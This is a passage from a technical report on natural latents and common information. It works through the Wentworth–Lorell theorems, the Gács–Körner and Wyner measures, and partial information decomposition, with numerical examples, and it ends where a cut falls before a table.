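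Any two natural latents therefore determine each other. In the exact case, they can differ only by a relabelling, as when one person records a gas's temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. If all the errors of both latents are at most ε bits, each latent has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other. For example, if Y is a noisy copy of a bit X that flips one time in a thousand, X and Y are both natural latents to within 0.011 bits, and each has 0.011 bits of entropy given the other.

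A largest redund can exist even when there is no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, the flips agree with probability 2/3. All four outcomes are possible, so every exact redund, including the largest, is a constant. A constant explains none of the 0.082 bits of dependence between the flips, so it fails the mediation condition.

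Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these two properties could explain why different minds arrive at similar concepts. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel has a reason to carry the smallest mediator, and one that must reach the same conclusions when any one input is missing has a reason to track the largest redund. They present this as an intuition. The theorems apply to latents that agents already have and don't predict which latents a learner will form.

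### The translation guarantee and its converse

Alice wants to be sure that her latent ΛA is a function of Bob's latent ΛB. If they agree on P(X1, X2), the theorem gives

H(ΛA|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + H(ΛA|X1) + H(ΛA|X2).

The first term depends on how well Bob's latent mediates, and Alice can check the other two without knowing anything about Bob.

For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a mediator and is a function of every mediator Bob could use. X1 and X2 are each mediators, so her latent is a function of X1 alone and of X2 alone. It is therefore a redund as well as a mediator, which makes it natural.

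The converse is just as robust to approximation. The most uncertainty that any of Bob's exact mediators can leave about Alice's latent is between the larger of her two redundancy errors and their sum. If the errors are 0.01 and 0.02 bits, that maximum is between 0.02 and 0.03 bits. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* makes the corresponding argument for noisy latents, where Alice's latent has to be computable from Bob's plus independent noise.

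The assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator is necessary because a latent can be translatable without explaining any of the dependence between the observables. A constant, for example, is always translatable because it is a function of anything Bob might use.

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the guarantee to scientific theories, using Newtonian gravity and general relativity as their example. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory has latents that explain all the dependence between those parts. Then any natural latent of the old theory over the two parts is a function of the new theory's latents. A scientist could in principle check this before the new theory exists.

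The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Bob's latent may contain details that Alice's lacks. It also doesn't mean that the function is easy to find or compute. A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post pointed out that a learner with a lot of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete classification of types of tree. The information would still be there, but it wouldn't be easily accessible. The reviewer thought this mattered little for communication and more for anyone trying to interpret the learner's model from outside.

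### The median of 1,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of the theorem. Carol has a coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is 1 if at least half the flips are heads and 0 otherwise. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. X1 and X2 are the two batches of flips, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

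The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Carol can calculate Λ′ from the first batch, so H(Λ′|X1) is also zero. The remaining error is her uncertainty about the first median when she has seen only the second batch. If N1 and N2 are the numbers of heads and n = 1,000, then N2 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n, and

P(N1 | N2) = C(n, N1) · B(N1 + N2 + 1, 2n − N1 − N2 + 1) / B(N2 + 1, n − N2 + 1),

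where C is the binomial coefficient and B the beta function. Summing over N1 from 500 to 1,000 gives the probability that the median is 1. Averaging the entropy of that prediction over all values of N2 gives H(Λ′|X2) = 0.058 bits.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is seriously uncertain for about 6% of possible coins. For those coins, its uncertainty is up to 1 bit.

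If Carol knows only that each redundancy error is at most 0.058 bits, the theorem gives H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. If she tracks the two errors separately, the bound is 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The true value is lower, about 0.041 bits, because the exact bias predicts the first batch better than another 1,000 flips do. Someone who knows the bias and guesses the median from it is wrong about 1.3% of the time.

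The median is far from being a natural latent, since the two batches still share about 2.9 bits of information given the median. But the theorem requires only that Λ′ be a redund, so it applies even to crude summaries like this one.

### More than two observables

With strong redundancy, the theorem holds unchanged for n observables. If all n are independent given Λ, then so is any pair, and the proof can use the pair with the smallest redundancy errors. The bound therefore doesn't grow with n.

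Weak redundancy guarantees only that Λ′ can be recovered from the sets X−i. Two such sets overlap in everything except X1 and X2 (if those are the observables left out), so they are not independent given Λ, and the two-variable proof does not apply to them. The proof has to take the observables one at a time. If Λ is an exact mediator and Λ′ is a function of all the observables together,

H(Λ′|Λ) = Σ I(Λ′;Xi|Λ,X<i) ≤ Σ I(Λ′;Xi|Λ,X−i) ≤ Σ H(Λ′|X−i),

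where X<i stands for the observables before Xi. The middle step uses mediation: given Λ and X<i, the later observables reveal nothing about Xi, so adding them can't reduce what Λ′ reveals about it. Each observable contributes its own error, and the bound grows with n.

A better proof could not avoid this growth. Suppose 100 independent alarms each ring with probability 0.001, and let Λ′ be the record of which ones rang. Let Λ be a constant, which is an exact mediator because the alarms are independent. Any 99 alarms leave h(0.001) = 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about the record, which is the weak error. Since a constant carries no information about the record, H(Λ′|Λ) is the record's whole entropy of 1.14 bits, exactly 100 times the weak error.

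### Agents who do not predict alike

Everything so far assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables. For exact redunds, it is enough that every combination of values Bob considers possible is also possible for Alice. Then f1(X1) = f2(X2) is certain in Bob's model too, so his mediator determines their common value, however much his probabilities differ from hers.

Approximate redunds lack this protection. An average error in bits can be tiny because the problem cases are improbable, even if those cases involve a lot of information. Another agent may consider the same cases normal. Wentworth (2024) constructs an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

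X1 and X2 are strings of 1 million bits, the input and output of a communication channel. Under the distribution P0, the channel works perfectly: X1 is uniformly random and X2 = X1. Under Q0, the channel is broken, and X1 and X2 are independent random strings. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each leaves a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ for the alternative:

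P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P0 + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q0 (Alice),

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P0 + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q0 (Bob).

The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction. If the strings match, Alice's probability for them is about 2⁵⁰ times Bob's, since he gives a match a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰. If they differ, Bob's probability is about 2⁵⁰ times hers. Strings drawn from either distribution are nearly always about 2⁵⁰ times as probable under that distribution as under the other, so the expected log ratio is about 50 bits.

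For Alice, Λ = X1 is an excellent natural latent because it is an exact mediator and a function of X1. Someone who sees only X2 lacks information about Λ only if the channel is broken, and then at most 1 million bits, so the redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or roughly a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is an excellent natural latent. Its redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is the mutual information of the strings under Q, which is also about a billionth of a bit.

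Two agents whose distributions diverge by 50 bits can have natural latents that differ by 1 million bits. For strings of N bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, the divergence is about M, and the latents differ by N bits. With M = 50, the errors stay below 0.001 bits even when N is a trillion. Therefore, no bound on the difference between the latents can be proportional to the divergence between the distributions.

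The example does not contradict the theorem, because each latent is far from natural under the other agent's distribution. Under Alice's distribution, the constant latent leaves about 1 million bits of dependence between the strings.

*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) says that essentially the same problem arises when 1% noise on a shared bit leaves no exact redund except a constant. The comparison is fair for exact latents, but 1% noise on a single bit matters little for approximate ones, since the redundancy error of Λ = X is only 0.045 bits. The error depends on the size of the latent as well as the probability of the noise. If the same 1% chance of noise applied to a whole million-bit string, the error would be about 10,000 bits.

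### Whether such a change is a fault

Several commenters on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* thought the latents ought to change in a case like this. One imagined a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between two competing theories of neural activity. Researchers who read it would reorganise their whole picture of the brain because of a small amount of text. Another commenter expected sudden changes of this kind, as in phase transitions, but would have been more comfortable if they were confined to a small set of distributions.

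Fifty bits is also a lot of evidence, equivalent to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, and anyone who sees a single pair of strings can tell P from Q by checking whether they match. The post concedes that P and Q are intuitively very different distributions. One commenter doubted that people or AI systems trained on slightly different data would differ in this way. These replies defend the definition well as an account of how one learner's concepts should change. They don't restore Alice's guarantee, because she may have to communicate with Bob before either sees the decisive evidence.

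The post considers three remedies. One is to measure closeness by something other than KL divergence, but Wentworth and Lorell want to connect the theory to thermodynamics, and KL divergence suits that purpose well. Another is to assume that there is one true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are natural over it.

The remaining option is to require a particular natural latent, built by redrawing each observable from its distribution given all the others. This latent is competitively optimal, which *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* explains as having errors within some bound of the best achievable. In the example, Alice's and Bob's versions still differ by about 1 million bits in how much they reveal about X. But their distributions for X given the latent differ by only about 100 bits on average, so the two agents nearly agree on what each value of the latent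 implies. A July 2024 addition to the post extends this result to any two distributions, with a bound that grows with the number of observables.

A simpler latent works even better for the broken channel. Let Γ equal the common string if X1 and X2 match, and be blank otherwise. The table gives each latent's largest error, in bits, under each agent's distribution.

| Latent | Alice (P) | Bob (Q) |
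|---|---|---|
| X1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 |
| Constant | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Γ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Γ is an excellent natural latent for both Alice and Bob, and they agree exactly on what each of its values implies about the strings. They disagree only about how often Γ is blank. One commenter had suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latent, and Γ roughly fits that description. The two conditions allow Alice and Bob to choose Γ, but also allow the choices that make translation impossible.

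### Latents that survive a change of weights

In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (August 2024), Wentworth and Lorell showed how an additional requirement could exclude the fragile choices. They started by asking what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car, since redness seems to be a natural latent over the parts of each.

They take several distributions P1, ..., PK over the same observables and mix them with weights αk that add up to 1, keeping the rule P(Λ | X) fixed. If Λ is natural over the mixture and remains so when the weights change, they conclude that it is natural over every Pk. If "remains so" means that the errors stay below ε for every choice of weights, the conclusion is immediate, because one choice gives Pk all the weight.

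They also wanted a result that requires less. For redundancy, one set of weights is enough. If εk is the redundancy error of Λ under Pk, and ε is its error under the mixture, then

ε ≥ Σ αk εk, and so εk ≤ ε/αk.

For the deterministic version, this follows because someone who doesn't know which distribution produced the data is at least as uncertain about Λ, on average, as someone who does. If the mixture has an error of 0.001 bits, a distribution with a weight of 0.1 has an error of at most 0.01 bits. For very small weights, the bound can be very large. Alice's latent X1 has an error of 10⁻⁹ bits under P, and Q0 has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the bound on X1's error under Q0 is about 1 million bits, and the actual error is about the same. Giving P0 and Q0 equal weights would expose the problem, because X1's error would rise to about 500,000 bits, while Γ's would be 1 bit.

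A commenter illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. The latent is "market factors", which the firm can estimate from either half of the shares in an index. Suppose one model picks every price at random. In that model, one half of the shares gives no information about the other, so giving that model more weight would ruin the latent's redundancy.

The post's condition for mediation is that the gradient of the error with respect to the weights be "(locally) zero". This is too weak if it means zero at a single set of weights. Let X1 be a fair bit, with X2 = X1 under P1 and X2 = 1 − X1 under P2. With equal weights, the two bits are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent over the mixture. The constant's mediation error is 1 − h(a), where a is the weight of P1 and h is the binary entropy function. The gradient of this error is zero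 at a = ½, but the error is 1 bit under P1 and under P2.

The conclusion does hold if the gradient is zero throughout some range of weights around the original ones, at least when the variables have finitely many values. The mediation error is constant over that range because its gradient is zero there. In the finite case the error is also an analytic function of the weights, so it must be constant everywhere, including where one distribution has all the weight.

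## Two classical measures of common information as bounds

A mediator determines every redund, so no redund can contain more information than a mediator does. Péter Gács and János Körner (1973) measured the information in the largest exact redund, and Aaron Wyner (1975) measured the least information a mediator can carry about the observables. Mutual information lies between these two quantities, differing from the first by a mediation error and from the second by a redundancy error.

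### The largest exact redund

Gács and Körner's common information is the largest entropy of any variable that someone could compute from X alone and also from Y alone:

K(X;Y) = max H(Λ) over all Λ = f(X) = g(Y).

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, illustrate it with two perception systems at a road intersection, which label the same passing objects with different sets of labels. A third system has to translate both labels into a common one without seeing the object. Suppose the labels of System A (rows) and System B (columns) occur together with these probabilities:

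| | Sedan | SUV | Lorry | Long vehicle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Labeling everything "object" would always work but convey no information. We can find the finest common labels by starting with any row, adding every column where that row has a positive entry, then adding every row where those columns have a positive entry, and continuing until nothing new appears. These rows and columns form a connected block of the table. This table has three blocks: light vehicles, heavy vehicles and people. Trucks and buses are in the same block because System B may label either of them a long vehicle.

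*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) describes this procedure as a random walk that alternates between values of X and values of Y that can occur together. A variable that can be computed from either observable can't change during the walk, so it is constant on each block. The block is therefore the largest exact redund, and every other exact redund is a function of it. The three blocks have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so K = 1.485 bits.

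### The cheapest mediator

Wyner's common information is the least information about the observables that a mediator can contain:

C(X;Y) = min I(X,Y;Λ) over all mediators Λ.

A mediator divides the probability in each cell of the table among its values. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, use the fact that each value's share of the table must be a multiple of a product distribution. The cells where that share is positive therefore form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns.

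In the example, the light vehicles and the people each form a rectangle, but the heavy vehicles don't, because System B never labels a bus as a lorry. The mediator that carries the least information covers the heavy-vehicle block with two overlapping rectangles, the truck row and the long-vehicle column, and splits the probability of their shared cell equally between them. This gives C = 1.685 bits.

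Finding the blocks of a table is quick, but Bruno and Vaccaro prove that computing C is NP-hard. They construct tables with n rows in which every positive cell has the same probability and every row has d positive cells. When the mediator is a copy of X, the quantity that C minimizes equals log₂ n bits. Another mediator gives a smaller value only if the table contains a rectangle of more than d positive cells, and deciding whether such a rectangle exists is a known NP-hard problem. Even approximating C to within 1/(8N²) bits is NP-hard, where N is the number of positive cells.

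We can at least make some tables smaller first. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that neither measure changes if we merge values of one observable that imply the same distribution for the other. "Sedan" and "SUV" both imply "car" with certainty, so we could treat them as one label.

### The coding problems behind the measures

Gács and Körner asked how much two people can agree on without communicating. Alice observes a long series of values of X, and Bob observes the matching series of values of Y. Each computes a string from their own series, and the two strings must be equal with probability close to 1. K is the maximum number of bits per observation they can obtain. They can achieve this rate by each writing down the block of every observation, in which case their strings always match. Allowing a small probability of disagreement does not increase the maximum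 rate.

Wyner's measure, C, is defined by the reverse problem. Two machines share a string of random bits, and each adds private randomness. One has to output a series of X values and the other a series of Y values, with nearly the correct joint distribution. C is the number of shared bits they need per pair.

C is also a communication rate in the Gray–Wyner network, where a sender describes both series using a common link to two receivers and a private link to each. One receiver has to reconstruct the X series and the other the Y series. The links must carry at least H(X,Y) bits per pair in total, and C is the lowest rate on the common link at which the total can reach this minimum. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) places Gács and Körner's measure, K, in the same network. K is the highest rate on the common link if neither receiver gets more bits than its own series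 requires, H(X) for one and H(Y) for the other. If a single receiver gets all three messages instead, the highest rate under the same restriction is exactly I(X;Y), as Ahlswede and Körner found.

### Mutual information lies between them

One identity gives both bounds. The chain rule splits I(X;Y,Λ) in two ways:

I(X;Λ) + I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(Λ;X|Y).

Adding I(Λ;Y|X) to both sides and rearranging gives, for any latent,

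I(X,Y;Λ) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X).

The last three terms are the mediation error and the two stochastic redundancy errors. If Λ is an exact redund, the redundancy errors are zero and I(X,Y;Λ) = H(Λ), so

H(Λ) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y).

If Λ is an exact mediator, the mediation error is zero, so

I(X,Y;Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) ≥ I(X;Y).

Therefore K ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C. I(X;Y) − K is the smallest mediation error of any exact redund, and C − I(X;Y) is the smallest total stochastic redundancy error of any exact mediator. In the intersection example, I(X;Y) = 1.561 bits, so the common labels leave 0.075 bits of dependence, all among the heavy vehicles, and the smallest total redundancy error of any exact mediator is 0.124 bits.

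If one gap is zero, so is the other. K equals I(X;Y) exactly when X and Y are independent within each block. The block is then a mediator as well as a redund, and it contains only I(X;Y) bits, so C also equals I(X;Y). Conversely, if C = I(X;Y), the mediator that attains C has no stochastic redundancy error. It is therefore an exact stochastic natural latent, which implies that an exact deterministic natural latent also exists. The deterministic latent is a redund with I(X;Y) bits of entropy, so K = I(X;Y).

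An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if X and Y are independent within each block, and the block is then the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell reached the same condition in September 2025 without using either measure. They describe the equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) as a deterministic constraint between the observables. An exact natural latent exists when the observables are independent given the value of such a constraint. That value must identify the whole block, because under independence every combination of values that are possible given the constraint has positive probability, so those values are all connected.

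Karakasis and Saad credit M. Kaplan with an equivalent description, which Wyner reported in 1975. The measures are equal when X consists of V and a private part X′, Y consists of V and a private part Y′, and X′ and Y′ are independent given V. The shared-bit example has this form, with V = S, and all three quantities are 1 bit.

### The noisy copy

All four pairs of values are possible in the noisy copy, so its table is a single block and K = 0. The mutual information is 0.531 bits.

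Wyner found that the cheapest mediator for this distribution is the hidden bit from the earlier examples. Given that bit, X and Y each have 0.298 bits of entropy, so

C = H(X,Y) − H(X,Y|Λ) = 1.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits.

Λ has zero mediation error, and its stochastic redundancy error is H(Y|X) − H(Y|Λ) = 0.469 − 0.298 = 0.171 bits from each side. The two redundancy errors total 0.342 bits, which equals C − I(X;Y).

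In the Gray–Wyner network, each redundancy error is the number of excess bits per pair that one receiver gets. The receiver that reconstructs X gets 0.873 bits per pair on the common link and 0.298 on its private link, for a total of 1.171. Reconstructing X takes only 1 bit, so the other 0.171 bits are useful only for reconstructing Y.

The best deterministic latent, a copy of X or Y, has a total error of 0.469 bits. Wyner's latent has a lower total only because the stochastic errors don't include the latent's own noise. Measured by H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) instead, its total is 0.596 bits, higher than the copy's.

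### Why slight noise reduces K to zero

If X and Y are identical fair bits, K, I(X;Y) and C are all 1 bit. If noise flips Y one time in a thousand, I(X;Y) falls to 0.989 bits and C to 0.999, but K drops to zero, because a tiny probability in an empty cell is enough to connect two blocks. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that, in general, Wyner's measure C is a uniformly continuous function of the distribution, while Gács and Körner's measure K is discontinuous.

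Alice and Bob can't remove the noise by looking at many observations, even though error-correcting codes remove noise in a similar way. Hans Witsenhausen explained why in 1975. His argument uses the maximal correlation of X and Y, the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. If a table has two or more blocks, Alice and Bob can both compute whether they are in the first one, so the maximal correlation is 1. For a finite table with one block, it is below 1.

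In the noisy copy, flipping with probability 0.1 gives a maximal correlation of 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. A series of independent pairs has the same maximal correlation as a single pair. If Alice and Bob each compute a fair bit from any number of observations, their bits therefore agree with probability at most (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. They reach this bound if each outputs their first observation. Error-correcting codes can't help because they require a sender to add redundancy before the noise occurs, and nobody can do that here.

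Normally distributed variables have the same problem. K is zero for any correlation ρ strictly between −1 and 1, even though the mutual information has no upper limit. For a positive ρ, Wyner's measure is ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), so

C − I(X;Y) = log₂(1 + ρ).

If ρ = 0.99, then I(X;Y) = 2.83 bits and C = 3.82 bits. As ρ approaches 1, the smallest total redundancy error an exact mediator can have approaches 1 bit, or half a bit from each side. The two batches of noisy measurements discussed earlier also had an error of about half a bit each. No other exact mediator could have reduced their total error much below 1 bit.

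### Relaxed versions

A small K does not rule out a good approximate natural latent. For example, if Y is a copy of the bit X with a flip probability of 0.001, K is 0, but X itself is a good approximate latent. *Maximum Entropy Functions* (2016) relaxes Gács and Körner's definition to allow this latent. It only requires the common variable to be a function f(X) with H(f(X)|Y) ≤ δ, where H(f(X)|Y) is the deterministic redundancy error with respect to Y. In the example, the relaxed measure jumps from 0 to 1 bit when δ reaches H(X|Y), which is 0.011 bits for a flip probability of 0.001 and 0.469 bits for a flip probability of 0.1.

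Allowing noise in the latent doesn't help unless the constraint is also approximate. Karakasis and Saad describe a stochastic version by Kleinman and colleagues, which requires P(Λ|X) and P(Λ|Y) to be equal for every pair that can occur. These distributions must then be constant on each block, so Λ can't contain more than K bits about X. Kleinman and colleagues' method penalises differences between the two distributions instead of forbidding them, so it can find information that X and Y share only approximately.

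C can be misleading too, because it requires exact mediation. For example, the joint distribution could be a table with a million rows and a million columns in which a random 1% of the cells are zero and the rest are equally probable. The observables then have only about 0.014 bits of mutual information, so a constant is an excellent approximate natural latent. But an exact mediator has to cover the nonzero cells with rectangles that contain no zeros. With overwhelming probability, no such rectangle has more than about 40 million of the trillion cells. Each value of the mediator must therefore exclude nearly all of the table, which makes C at least 14 bits. Removing the 0.014 bits of dependence exactly thus requires a total redundancy error of about 14 bits or more.

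Yu and Tan describe a relaxed version of Wyner's measure that requires only I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ δ. For the random table, the relaxed measure is zero once δ reaches 0.015 bits. This version is closely related to stochastic natural latents, because the identity above gives

total stochastic error = I(X,Y;Λ) + 2 I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y).

Since I(X;Y) is fixed, the best stochastic natural latent minimises the information in the latent plus twice its mediation error. Adding one bit of mediation error therefore lowers the total error if it removes more than two bits of information from the latent. In the noisy copy, the latent with a total error of 0.269 bits contains 0.682 bits about the observables, compared with 0.873 for Wyner's latent. It contains 0.191 fewer bits of information but has 0.059 bits of mediation error, so its total error is about 0.073 bits lower.

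Some distributions have a lot of mutual information that no single variable represents well. *Beyond Mutual Information* (2026) studies how far an explicit shared component can "materialize" mutual information. It uses spectral graph theory to construct pairs of variables for which this is nearly as hard as possible.

### More than two observables

Both definitions extend directly to more observables. For K, the common variable must be a function of each observable, and for C, all the observables must be independent given Λ. As Karakasis and Saad explain, adding an observable can only reduce K, because the common variable must satisfy another constraint. It can only increase C, because Λ must account for more dependence.

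Their example of this growth, from Liu, Xu and Chen, has three observables. We can simplify it by leaving out the private parts and letting U, V and T be independent fair bits:

X1 = (U, V), X2 = (V, T), X3 = (T, U).

Each pair has one bit in common, and that bit is an exact natural latent for the pair, so both measures equal 1 bit. For all three observables together, C rises to 3 bits because a mediator must include U, V and T, but K falls to zero because none of these bits appears in all three observables.

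The three observables therefore have no exact natural latent under strong redundancy. Under weak redundancy, (U, V, T) is an exact natural latent, because any two observables together determine all three bits. K extends strong redundancy to many observables, so it doesn't measure what weak redundancy allows.

K is still at most C for any number of observables, because a mediator determines every redund. The two are equal if and only if an exact natural latent exists in the strong sense. If K = C, the mediator with the least information about the observables contains none beyond what the largest redund contains, so that redund must also be a mediator.

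### Minimum mediators and maximum redunds

Daniel C, in *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, uses similar bounds to describe the conflict between the two conditions. A maximum redund has the most entropy of any exact redund, and a minimum mediator has the least entropy of any exact mediator. The first has K bits of entropy. The entropy of the second is called the common entropy, G, and it can be larger than C because it also counts noise in the latent. Bruno and Vaccaro give the ordering

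C ≤ G ≤ min{H(X), H(Y)}.

For the noisy copy, the minimum mediator records which of two cases applies. In the first, which has probability 4/9, both observables are 1. In the second, each is independently 0 with probability 0.9. Together, the cases reproduce the four probabilities of the noisy copy. The mediator has h(4/9) = 0.991 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for Wyner's latent, but it contains more information about the observables.

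| Latent | Entropy | I(X,Y;Λ) | Mediation error | Total stochastic redundancy error | Total deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 1 | 0.873 | 0 | 0.342 | 0.596 |
| Minimum mediator | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.503 |
| Copy of X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

Daniel C argues that the entropy of the latent controls the trade-off between its errors. This is easiest to see if Λ is a function of the observables. Let T = I(X;Λ) + I(Y;Λ). Then

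mediation error = I(X;Y) + H(Λ) − T,

total deterministic redundancy error = 2H(Λ) − T.

For a fixed entropy, increasing T reduces both errors, so the remaining choice is how much entropy to allow. If the entropy is below K, we can add shared information without creating any redundancy error. If it is above G, we can use a smaller latent and still have exact mediation. Reducing one error requires accepting more of the other only when the entropy is between K and G.

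Daniel C also relates these extreme latents to the ones that guarantee translation. A maximum redund determines every other exact redund, as the blocks of the table show. The corresponding result for mediators holds only if some mediator is a function of every other mediator. The noisy copy has no such mediator, because it would have to be a function of X alone and also of Y alone, and only constants are. Swapping 0 and 1 in the minimum mediator gives a second mediator with the same entropy, and neither determines the other.

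He concludes that an approximate natural latent exists exactly when the range from K to G is small. He is right that a small range is sufficient, because the maximum redund is then nearly natural. Its mediation error is I(X;Y) − K, which is at most G − K. But a small range is not necessary when K and G are defined by exact conditions. If noise flips Y once in a thousand times, the range runs from 0 to almost 1 bit, yet a copy of X is natural to within 0.011 bits. The range closes if redunds are allowed that much error, because the copy of X then counts as a redund with 1 bit of entropy.

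## How the condition compares with measures of redundant information

Gács and Körner's common information measures what X and Y share with each other. Neuroscientists more often want to know what two neurons share about a third variable, such as how much of the pair's information about a stimulus could be learned from either neuron alone. The usual framework for such questions is partial information decomposition.

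### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, start from a set of sources, X1, ..., Xn, and a target Z. With two sources, they divide the information about Z into a redundant part that either source provides, a part unique to each source, and a synergistic part that only the two together provide. The parts have to satisfy

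I(Z;X1) = Red + Unq1,

I(Z;X2) = Red + Unq2,

I(Z;X1,X2) = Red + Unq1 + Unq2 + Syn.

If both sources are copies of Z, all the information is redundant. If Z is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, all of it is synergistic. But three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one part needs its own definition, and Williams and Beer define redundancy. They first measure what a source reveals about one value of the target:

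I(Z=z;Xi) = Σ P(xi|z) log₂ (P(z|xi)/P(z)).

For each z, they take the smallest amount that any source provides, and then average over the target:

I_min = Σ P(z) min I(Z=z;Xi), with the minimum over the sources i.

With more than two sources, redundancy and synergy can combine. For example, the collection {1}{23} stands for information available both from X1 alone and from X2 and X3 together. No set in a collection may contain another, because the larger set would add no restriction. One collection lies below another if every set in the upper collection contains some set from the lower one. Information available from every set in the lower collection is then also available from every set in the upper one, so redundancy never decreases as you move up. This ordering is called the redundancy lattice, and it has 4 collections for two sources, 18 for three and 166 for four. Each collection's atom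 is the new information at that collection, which equals its redundancy minus the sum of all the atoms below it.

### The two-bit copy

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let the target be the pair Z = (X1, X2). Whichever of its four values Z takes, learning either X1 or X2 raises that value's probability from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. The minimum is therefore always 1 bit, so I_min = 1 bit. The equations then give zero unique information and 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit of synergy.

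Most critics find this unacceptable, because X1 reveals only the first half of the pair and X2 only the second. They would count 2 bits of unique information and no redundancy. Malte Harder and colleagues objected that I_min can treat information as redundant when the sources provide equal amounts of it, even if its content differs. They proposed the identity axiom, which requires the redundancy of two sources about their own pair to equal I(X1;X2). A weaker axiom requires only that this redundancy be zero when the sources are independent.

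*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument in defence of the result. The argument renames the target's four values A, B, C and D. If the value is A, X1 rules out C and D, while X2 rules out B and D. For someone who only asks whether the value is A, each source rules out half of the probability. The new names also hide that the target consists of two separate bits, so anyone who thinks names should not matter can't appeal to that fact.

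### What counts as the same information

The main alternatives to I_min replace its comparison of amounts with a stricter test. Nils Bertschinger and colleagues, in *Quantifying unique information* (2013), based theirs on decisions. As *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains, if Alice's source has unique information, she must be able to prove that she knows something the other source does not reveal. Whether she can do so depends only on how each source separately relates to the target. The measure therefore considers every joint distribution Q that preserves the pairs (Z, X1) and (Z, X2):

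Red = I(Z;X1) + I(Z;X2) − min I_Q(Z;X1,X2), with the minimum over Q.

For the two-bit copy, Z determines both sources, so there is only one such Q, and Red = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The same calculation gives I(X1;X2) whenever the target is the pair (X1, X2), so this measure, which works only for two sources, satisfies the identity axiom.

*Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* (Griffith, Chong and colleagues, 2013) instead requires an actual shared variable. Its measure is the most information about Z that any variable Q can carry, provided Q can be computed from each source alone. The best Q is always the Gács-Körner common part (which block of the probability table the outcome falls in), and this is the largest exact redund.

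This measure misses redundancy between sources that agree imperfectly. In an example from Griffith and colleagues, the target is a copy of X1, and X2 differs from X1 once in a thousand times. They think the redundancy should be 0.99 bits, but their measure gives zero. In *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, Griffith and Ho (2014) relaxed the requirement H(Q|Xi) = 0 to I(Q;Z|Xi) = 0, so Q no longer has to be determined by each source, as long as it adds no information about the target to what that source provides. With Q = X2, this gives 0.99 bits.

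Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, generalised the idea by analogy with sets. The intersection of several sets is the largest set contained in all of them, so redundancy should be the most information about Z in any Q that is less informative than every source. He calls Q less informative than Xi if adding noise to Xi can reproduce the relation between Q and Z. David Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when Q is no more useful than Xi for any decision that depends on Z.

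Other definitions of "less informative" give other measures. For example, requiring Q to be a function of each Xi gives the common-part measure. Gomes and Figueiredo (2023) added three more measures of this kind in *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition*. They also proved that any ordering that satisfies Kolchinsky's axioms gives a measure that satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms.

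The table gives the redundancy, in bits, for the two-bit copy, this report's running examples, and a target that is 1 only if two independent fair bits are both 1.

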